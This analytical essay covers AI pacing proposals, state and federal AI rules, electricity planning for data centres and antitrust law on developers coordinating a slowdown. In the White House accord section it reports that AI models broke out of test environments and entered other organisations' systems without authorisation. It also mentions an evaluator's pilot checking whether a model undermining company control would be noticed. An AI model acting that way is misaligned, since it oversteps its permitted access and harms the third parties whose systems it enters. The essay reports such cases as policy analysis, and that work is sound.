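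Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. If they showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei would confine this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

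Unlike a pact, such a law would apply to companies that didn't want to cooperate. It would also make racing less profitable, since a company gains little by finishing first with a model it can't sell. But the proposal focuses on release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, the stage that Apollo thinks late testing misses. The embedded evaluators that Amodei later called for would cover that stage.

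The charge of entrenchment applies to this proposal too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing. If testing a model cost $10 million (an invented figure), a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million would limit the cost of one test to 2% of revenue for the companies still covered. But Amodei's June proposal sets its threshold in computing power, so a young company that had raised enough money to train a very large model might have to pay for testing before it had earned anything. Congress could reduce this problem by subsidising the tests or charging for them in proportion to revenue.

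The *Washington Examiner* piece also warns of harm to open-source models, which anybody can download and run. These models pose a real difficulty for a law of this kind because a company cannot recall copies from other people's computers, as it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. A regulator would therefore have good reason to be stricter about the release of open models, and their developers would have good reason to complain.

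Three states have passed less demanding laws, all with Anthropic's support. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

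For the smallest company that New York's law covers, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. But the state laws also require each company to publish its safety framework, so rivals can read what it has committed to do without negotiating a private pact to get that information.

Some arrangements fall between private and public rule-making. Amodei supports Hassabis's idea for an AI counterpart to FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. (Nuclear power also has its own industry body.) Such an organisation can draw on the companies' expertise and still punish members that break the rules. Whether it would satisfy Ferguson or Gomez would depend largely on how much say smaller companies had.

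### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 carries the president's signature, but no statute backs it. The first of its four layers, internal controls, should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. That last provision followed several incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

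The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

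At first the accord had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines of 31 December and 31 January, and the 31 December deadline applies to both internal safety teams and outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

As of 5 December, neither deadline has passed. Anthropic and OpenAI already use outside evaluators, but not all of that work assesses whether a company's controls are effective, which is what the accord calls for. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI comes close, because it examines whether anyone would notice a model undermining the company's control. METR's November report on Anthropic instead measured how much AI was speeding up research. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

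The accord is best described as self-regulation with a government sponsor, much like the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023. It is hard to call it regulation when nobody can enforce it. It isn't much of an agreement among rivals either, because each company promised to control its own models and could put all four layers in place without speaking to the other five. The only joint element is the regular meetings on standards. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so a company that wanted to slow down would have no assurance that its competitors would too.

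If all six companies adopt the detailed minimum in the January standards, outsiders will be able to compare the companies, and Congress will have a text it could turn into law. Such a law would bind companies that never signed the accord. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would then apply again, because established companies would have drafted the conditions that newcomers have to meet.

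## Three views on how to plan electricity for AI

Electricity planning involves a similar choice between cooperation, market pressure and public rules. Some people want developers, utilities and governments to build a shared forecast of what AI will need. Others think the forecast matters little as long as developers pay for everything they ask for. Town councils, campaigners and some academics doubt that developers should get all the power they want, regardless of who pays.

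### A shared forecast

The best argument for a shared forecast is that the grid is slow to build. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a new transmission line in the United States can take more than seven to ten because of delays over permits and routes, according to Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). A utility that waits for construction of a data centre to start before it plans the line will be years late. It has to plan from an estimate of demand in the 2030s, and supporters of a shared forecast want that estimate to be accurate.

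The IEA has pressed this case since at least December 2024, when it brought together governments, energy companies, technology firms and academics in Paris. The IEA's *Chair’s Summary of the High-Level Roundtable on Energy & AI* records a worry that data centres were being built faster than the infrastructure to supply them, and that gaps in the data made projections unreliable. Participants wanted common definitions and more data collection and sharing. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, closed by calling for "trusted sharing of data" on data centres' capacity, consumption, power purchases and efficiency. The summary is the chair's account, so it doesn't commit anyone who attended.

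The IEA now runs an Energy and AI Observatory, where it publishes data on planned data centres and the power they are likely to use. In the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, Birol also announced a platform where governments and industry would regularly discuss energy and AI.

All of this is voluntary, and a company can attend every meeting without sharing its most useful plans. In a voluntary G7 reporting scheme that Tanner and colleagues describe, 18 of the first 20 responses mentioned energy or the environment, but each company largely chose its own metrics. The European Union goes further by requiring large data centres to report their total energy consumption. This helps planners establish how much data centres use today, but they also need to know what companies will build next.

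Microsoft offers utilities "early transparency" about its projected needs and says it will contract for electricity in advance. OpenAI promises in *Stargate Community* (2026) to plan "transparently and proactively" with utilities, regulators and grid operators. But a utility that knows everything about one campus may still not know whether the developer has made duplicate requests to other utilities. A shared forecast would add up developers' plans across regions and count each campus once.

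### Making developers pay

Supporters of payment want developers to pay for the electricity capacity they request, whether or not they use it. A developer would then have a strong reason not to request more than it needs, because it would lose its own money if it overestimated. Taken to its conclusion, this argument means that planners need no common forecast, since they can build what developers have agreed to pay for.

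The Trump administration is the most prominent supporter of this approach. In January 2026 it intervened in PJM's power market so that technology companies would pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need "whether they use it or not", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Two months later, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

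The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments. The companies will provide new generation and pay for upgrades to the grid. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates even if they don't use the electricity. They will hire and train local workers. They will also work with grid operators to make supply more reliable, and lend their back-up generators during shortages "whenever possible".

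The promise to pay for unused power matters most to planners. In an invented example, a utility spends $2 billion on lines and substations for a campus and expects to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the campus closes after five years, $1.5 billion is still outstanding, before interest. Spread over a million other customers, that is $1,500 each. Under the pledge, the developer would owe that money instead, but only if its negotiated rate required it. The pledge has no penalty for a company that negotiates a weak rate.

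On the day of the signing, Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy experts had told Politico the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the price rises that data centres cause. Trump said the pledge would also give the companies "some PR help" with local opposition.

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* describes two ways data centres raise other people's bills. They require new lines and substations, and their demand leaves less spare supply, which pushes up the price of electricity for everybody. Paying for the equipment may therefore not be enough, because a company that starts drawing power before the new power stations open can still raise its neighbours' bills.

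Anthropic is not among the pledge's seven signatories, but it has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Where new generation isn't yet running, it has also promised to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate the data centres' effect on prices, and to cover that cost. The experts would have to estimate what prices would have been without the data centres, which requires good figures on everybody else's demand as well as Anthropic's. They would therefore need much of the data that the IEA wants to collect.

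Microsoft promised in January to ask regulators for rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. It said that asking the public to help pay because AI will be so beneficial would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic". A week later, OpenAI made a similar promise about Stargate, its programme of data-centre campuses. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details of both plans were still unclear.

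OpenAI's plans for some projects are more specific. In Wisconsin, its partners are underwriting all the investment in power infrastructure through a dedicated rate. In Michigan, the campus will draw on the utility DTE's existing supply, and the project will pay for a new battery. OpenAI says this should not affect other customers' supply or rates. That may be true while DTE has spare capacity, but a battery only stores electricity, so the campus still uses some of the capacity that would otherwise be available to other new customers.

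Leased computing is a bigger gap. Anthropic makes its commitments directly only where it develops data centres with partners. Where it leases capacity in existing ones, it is still "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. Microsoft's promise covers the data centres it builds, owns and operates. If one company runs the model, another owns the servers and a private-equity fund owns the building, nearby households may have no promise from any of them to cover their higher electricity bills.

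Money also can't shorten every delay. Microsoft itself points to shortages of transformers and high-voltage equipment, so some developers would have to wait even if all of them offered to pay in full.

### Power as a public decision

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, approaches electricity as a safety issue. She told Huamani and Chan that a coordinated slowdown among companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Her alternatives included regulation that limits AI companies' access to electricity, water and the other resources that data centres need. A government could do this without waiting for the companies to agree.

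American states and towns are already restricting data centres, mostly because they worry about bills, water, noise and the grid. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. It pauses discretionary environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more while a state agency studies their effects. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centres that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education, so New York has begun to distinguish, crudely, between uses of computing.

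The legislature has passed a broader bill, which was on its way to Hochul in early December. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that many upstate residents and environmental groups want her to sign it. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium in April. She supported a temporary pause but wanted an exemption for a project already under way at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

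Local governments have moved faster than the states. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) cites a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia that had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November. The group counted 196 passed in June, July and August, but only 28 in September. The most common length is one year. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) points out that most moratoria are pauses while officials write standards, not permanent bans, but the differing local rules that follow add time and expense to projects.

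Voters favoured limiting development in 46 of the 47 ballot measures on data centres decided by 13 November 2026, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. These votes tend to take place where a data centre is already controversial, so they probably overstate national opposition, but a developer choosing a site would still be unwise to ignore them.

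The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* argues for a temporary national moratorium because data centres built elsewhere can still affect places that have local ones. A new data centre can raise bills for every customer in a utility's service area, including those in a town that refused to host it. Developers also respond to local opposition by moving nearby, as one did when it moved a project from Memphis across the state line. A town that restricts data centres on its own is therefore in much the same position as a company that takes precautions on its own. The town gives up the tax revenue and may still get the higher bills.

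In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop new data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that the bill was widely viewed as unlikely to advance. Congress has instead passed a law to speed up federal permits for infrastructure, which Trump signed on 3 December. But data centres typically don't need federal permits, so states and localities will keep most of the power to stop them.

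Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) objects that a pause is useful only if officials use it to collect and publish data. New York's order cites nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests in the state's connection queue, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). If developers there request five to ten times what they will build, as some estimates suggest for the industry, they will build only about 1.2 to 2.4 GW. An accurate count of the data centres likely to be built would therefore be as useful to a state rationing power as to a utility supplying it.

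### Overbuilding, shortage and growth

The three views differ partly over who should bear the cost of a mistake. Suppose a planner must decide now how many gigawatts to build for data centres in a region. Each gigawatt that stands idle costs *o*, and each gigawatt that the region lacks costs *s*. It is worth adding another gigawatt as long as the chance that somebody will need it, multiplied by *s*, exceeds the chance that nobody will, multiplied by *o*. The planner should therefore stop at the capacity *K* where:

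probability that demand is at or below *K* = *s* / (*s* + *o*)

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10 GW, and shortage is three times as costly as overbuilding, the formula gives 0.75 and the planner should build 8 GW. If overbuilding is three times as costly as shortage, the formula gives 0.25 and the planner should build 4 GW, so two planners with the same forecast could reasonably disagree by 4 GW.

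A shared forecast would narrow the range. If the companies' plans showed that demand would fall between 5 and 7 GW, the two planners would choose 6.5 and 5.5 GW, and their disagreement would shrink to 1 GW.

Having developers pay doesn't narrow the range, but it moves *o* from households to developers. A utility can then build extra capacity without putting its other customers at risk, provided the developer stays solvent and the contract holds. A moratorium or a cap lowers the top of the range, because planners don't have to prepare for 10 GW if a state will connect no more than 5 GW.

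The harm from a shortage is harder to assign. Developers face delays, but everybody on the same grid may face higher prices or, in the worst case, blackouts. A payment for idle equipment doesn't help a household whose power fails, so the pledge's promise about back-up generators is worth having even with its "whenever possible". It would help more if data centres used less power when demand is highest. Tanner and colleagues cite a Duke University study which found that if data centres did this during the few hours of highest demand each year, the American grid could take roughly 100 GW more data-centre load without new power plants. A cap creates a shortage deliberately, and AI companies and their customers bear most of it.

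The three views differ most on how to treat the companies' growth. Forecasters estimate it, but their forecasts also help cause it, because utilities build to meet them and data centres can then connect. Advocates of payment would let the companies decide how much to grow, as long as they pay the full cost of their power. Supporters of a moratorium think payment isn't enough, and that the public should first decide how much of this growth it wants and on what terms.

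OpenAI offers the boldest case for treating growth as given. It says that demand has risen even as its models have become more efficient, because cheaper intelligence is worth applying to more problems, and "there’s no limit to the problems that people want to solve". Demand may well rise as costs fall, but a company that sells the product is a poor judge of whether demand has a limit, and a utility shouldn't plan as if demand were unlimited.

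### Asking for a slower pace and more power

Some of the companies that called for a slower pace in September also want far more electricity. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would build 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029, and a year later its planned capacity was "well beyond halfway" toward that goal. Anthropic estimates that the whole American AI sector will need at least 50 GW over the next several years. An earlier version of the estimate, which Tanner and colleagues cite, was about twice New York City's peak demand by 2028. Microsoft, which also builds campuses for OpenAI, has contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the Midwestern market that MISO runs, more than double its current consumption.

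If data centres ran at 80% of capacity, OpenAI's 10 GW would use about 70 TWh a year, and the sector's 50 GW about 350 TWh. All American data centres together now use around 200 TWh a year, according to the IEA estimate that Microsoft quotes.

Much of the extra power requested could go to ordinary use of AI (inference) rather than training, so these requests may conflict with pacing less than they appear to. Suppose that inference now takes 85% of AI's electricity and training takes 15%, in line with some estimates of how the computing divides, and that both grow by 30% a year. After three years, total use would be 2.2 times its present level. If developers held training's electricity use at today's level and let inference grow, the total would still slightly more than double, ending up only about 8% lower than without the limit.

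Safety work needs computing too. Altman wrote in September that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Monitoring often means running one model to watch another, so monitoring all its agents could increase a company's electricity use.

But ordinary use is hard to separate from racing, because the automated AI research that worries Amodei also runs on inference. A developer can use the same chips to serve customers in the morning and to run automated research in the afternoon. Spare capacity therefore makes it easier to break an agreement on pace, even if the company built that capacity for customers.

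Whether the two requests conflict also depends on how strict the pacing is. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei described several possible agreements between governments. One is a "speed limit" on models that can improve themselves, which would leave most other uses of AI alone and could coexist with 50 GW of new capacity. The strictest would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. If the sector expected such a limit soon, it is hard to see why it would need so much power so quickly.

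The reasons the companies give for building conflict more plainly with caution, because they are arguments for speed. Anthropic says the country must build data centres quickly "to maintain its competitiveness on AI and national security", and OpenAI calls AI infrastructure vital for American competitiveness. Anthropic could reply that a country with a large lead in computing can slow down safely, and Amodei does argue that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. That reply works if the lead makes companies more cautious, but if every company uses its new capacity to stay ahead of the others, they will only compete on a larger scale.

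A cap on electricity, as Wachter suggests, would be a blunt way to prevent this. A company short of power would choose what to cut, and it might slow its chatbot or run fewer monitors before giving up a training run. New York's order does not distinguish between safety research and capabilities research, and a permit office would struggle to do so.

Utilities planning power lines for the 2030s have the more immediate problem of deciding whether OpenAI's target and Anthropic's estimate, which both predate the September calls for a slower pace, still hold. The developers are best placed to answer that. They could tell their utilities how much of the power they have requested is for serving customers, and how much they would no longer need if development slowed.

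## Whether competition law allows developers to cooperate

Competition authorities rarely object when a developer tells its utility how much power it will need, because the utility is a supplier. A developer that tells its rivals is sharing a business plan with competitors, and one that agrees with them to develop more slowly may be breaking the law. In September, the heads of two leading companies disagreed about whether they needed an exemption first. Amodei wanted the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work. Both could be right, because competition law treats a conversation about a security flaw very differently from an agreement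 to delay a model.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American statute against collusion, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. Anyone suing under section 1 must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrains trade.

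A company that slows down by itself does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then slow down too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that similar behaviour is not enough and that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement. But the agreement doesn't have to be formal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had talked to each other, because each had known that the plan called for joint action.

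Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The defendant can then point to a benefit for competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. A few kinds of agreement among rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se ("in itself"), and courts condemn them without hearing the companies' reasons.

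A pact to hold back new models looks like a limit on output. The leading case is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the body that runs American college sport had restricted how many football games its members could sell to television. The Supreme Court observed that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. It weighed this one under the rule of reason instead, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, but struck it down for reducing broadcasts and raising their price. Developers would have trouble getting even rule-of-reason review, because they already sell AI models without any pact.

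Developers would also want to argue that their pact protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had forbidden one another to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and a court could not decide otherwise for one profession. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges would be similarly unreceptive to this argument from AI companies, though they might be more lenient towards a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

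Developers have a better argument if they focus on how competition works in their market rather than on whether competition is too dangerous. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn limits on dentists' advertising without a fuller analysis, partly because patients cannot easily judge dentists' claims. Customers cannot easily judge a model's safety either, so common rules on testing and describing it could help them choose. This argument gives much less support to a limit on the speed of development, because customers can see for themselves that a new model writes better code than the old one.

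### Buist v. Anthropic

The September statements led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The users are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

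The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them. Subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so they get less for their money if improvements slow down and the price stays the same. The plaintiffs call this loss a quality-adjusted overcharge. They seek triple damages and an injunction to end the alleged agreement.

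Damages could be large. Suppose slower progress makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less each month (an invented figure). Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million over a year, and a court would triple that to $360 million. Each defendant could be liable for the whole amount.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas most plaintiffs in conspiracy cases look for secret emails. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. It also cites Altman's remark two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

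These statements are rather thin evidence of an agreement on pace. Nobody named a speed, a date or a model to hold back, and the outside evaluators that Altman promised don't restrict anybody's output. By contrast, the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received definite terms and acted on them.

The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, a claim that could prove more damaging. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The companies have a good defence if the group discussed how to test models, but they are at much greater legal risk if it discussed when to release them. The court could let the plaintiffs demand the group's records if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

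The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They read too much into both. Amodei asked for a waiver covering only some conversations, which suggests he thought others were already lawful. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", and much of that work, such as admitting evaluators, requires no agreement with a rival.

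The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected finished products, because development takes months. That makes past damages hard to prove, so an injunction, which requires only a threat of harm, may be the more realistic aim. The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns, and they don't need to, because under *Professional Engineers* good intentions are no defence to an unlawful restraint.

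According to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), even when the law they want would restrict competition.

Levine reported that, as of 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had set the first case conference for 23 December. The court had not certified a class, and there was no settlement.

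### Why a credible pause creates legal evidence

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Felstead thinks a developer's lawyers would worry less about eventually losing than about years of litigation, with triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. The game between companies A and B shows that even small legal costs might be enough to discourage cooperation. In the version where racing against a careful rival brings 2.5, mutual care brings each company 3. If legal costs take 0.5 from each company whenever both slow down under an agreement, mutual care brings only 2.5, so A gains nothing by being careful even if it is certain B will be.

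Felstead applies the law to the voluntary, contractual and auditor-run versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing. The voluntary version carries little legal risk because the companies may not have made an agreement, while a court might find the contractual version illegal per se. The auditor-run version's risk falls between the two. Each company contracts separately with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the companies.

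His main point is that the features that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Companies would need to commit to pausing, notify one another of failed tests, verify that everybody had stopped and punish anyone who hadn't. A plaintiff could use each of these to show what the companies had agreed and that they meant it. Keeping the pause vague would be safer in court, but would give each company less reason to believe that its rivals would stop.

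This is a serious problem for a joint limit, but not for all credible cooperation. Companies openly sign research contracts, which make the agreement easy to prove but don't make it unlawful. When companies agree to restrict output, however, a plaintiff can easily prove both that they agreed and that the agreement is unlawful.

A company might try to avoid an agreement by announcing that it will slow down if its rivals do, as Anthropic did in June, but this also carries legal risk. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after an executive told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge under a separate statute even if the rival never accepts. Anthropic's statement is much easier to defend because it concerned safety and named no prices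 or customers, but a more detailed public offer would come closer to an invitation to collude.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

No American agency can waive the Sherman Act on its own. The Justice Department and the FTC can decline to sue, but customers and states can still sue unless Congress authorizes removing that right. What Amodei called a waiver could therefore take several forms. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks the existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

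Companies planning a particular project can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which publicly states whether the department currently intends to challenge the project. EPRI obtained one in 2000 for a programme in which energy companies would exchange information about cyberattacks. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The Justice Department can change its mind later, however, and its letter does not stop anyone else from suing. The department also reviews only proposed conduct, so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for a letter now, it could cover their next project but not the meetings they have already held.

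These reviews can take months, but in March 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests related to the COVID-19 pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could do the same for a newly discovered danger in AI models if they considered it urgent.

General guidance would spare companies from asking the agencies about each project. The agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Felstead reported in June 2026 that the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and that several commenters had asked them to protect safety work among AI companies. He wants the agencies to explain when a court should weigh a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure cautious lawyers, but judges do not have to follow it, and the agencies could later withdraw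 it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers joint research firmer protection, because it is a statute. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Members who notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement also face only actual damages instead of triple damages. The government then publishes their names and the general subject of the work. Developers could use the Act for a project on detecting deception in models, but not for pacing, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' research outside the venture.

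The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange signs of a cyberattack or methods of defence. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a later extension ran to 30 September 2026. It covers exchanges after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Even without the exemption, the practical risk is small, since the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

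A government mandate would do the most to avoid the competition-law problem. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another, so Congress could require developers to stop at a given level of capability without any agreement between them. Amodei has since moved in this direction, and his second essay on pacing proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit internally. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

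Federal officials cannot exempt companies from competition law unless Congress has authorised them to. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), after oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The White House accord therefore gives its six signatories no general protection, even though the president signed it, and they should be as careful at its regular meetings on standards as at any other meeting of competitors.

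Finally, Congress could pass an exemption. The administration has been hostile to the companies' request for one, Law360 reported, but existing law may already offer a way to protect cooperation. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among competitors that serve national defence, and companies that keep to the approved terms gain a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.

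This is close to the waiver Amodei described, although he thought the government need not take part in the talks, and the Act requires official supervision. But the Act is not well suited to pacing, because Congress passed it largely to increase production for national defence. The administration would have to find that slowing AI development serves national defence, and Trump has argued that slower development would help China.

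Antitrust specialists don't generally support an exemption either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, asked a group of them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Respondents most often rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One wanted prompt business review letters and warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

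One respondent objected to the view that existing law is enough, arguing that it invites agencies and courts to trade off competition against safety. The respondent thought that *Professional Engineers* might forbid such a trade-off, that the agencies lacked the expertise to make it, and that people could then ask for the same treatment for other social goals. The respondent favoured guidance over an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The Chamber, a business lobby, gave neither the respondents' names nor a count of their votes, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many respondents held each view. Several respondents who thought existing law was sufficient were talking about "legitimate cooperation" or bodies that set standards, so they might not defend an agreement to slow down.

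### Six arrangements, from low to high risk

Telling a rival about a vulnerability carries the least risk. The rival can repair its model sooner, and neither company gives up any freedom to compete. The 2015 cyber-threat law, if it is in force, clearly applies to a warning about an attempt to steal a model. It may not cover a warning about a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen, because using such a prompt isn't necessarily an attack on a computer system. But that warning would probably be lawful even without the law's protection, as long as the companies don't include their release dates.

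Joint safety research carries nearly as little legal risk, particularly if the companies notify the agencies under the research Act. They should be able to publish the results, use them in competing products and continue their own projects. A promise not to pursue a rival line of research would be far riskier, even if it were in the same contract.

A common test standard carries somewhat more risk because the companies that write it can use it against competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that set the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued under antitrust law and won, and the Supreme Court upheld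 its victory. The Court also recognised that private standards can help competition when experts set them through a fair process.

AI developers could reduce this risk by giving smaller companies, customers and independent researchers a real vote on the standard. They could also let each company decide what to do with its score. If the developers all promise not to release a model that fails, the standard becomes a joint limit on releases.

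Sharing power plans raises a different problem, because the plans show where a competitor will expand and how much computing it will be able to sell. The least risky way to pool them is for an independent data holder to collect rivals' confidential figures and publish only totals. Two Supreme Court cases from the timber industry show why. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), hardwood producers sent their association detailed reports on prices, sales and stocks, and estimates of future production. The association circulated much of this and warned members against producing too much. The Court found a violation. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), it allowed another association to circulate averages and summaries that did not reveal individual companies' figures.

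Even totals can reveal a company's plans if they cover few companies. If two developers are planning campuses in a region and the data holder publishes a total of 6 GW, the developer planning 2.5 GW can work out that the other is planning 3.5 GW. With five developers, each can work out only the combined total for the other four.

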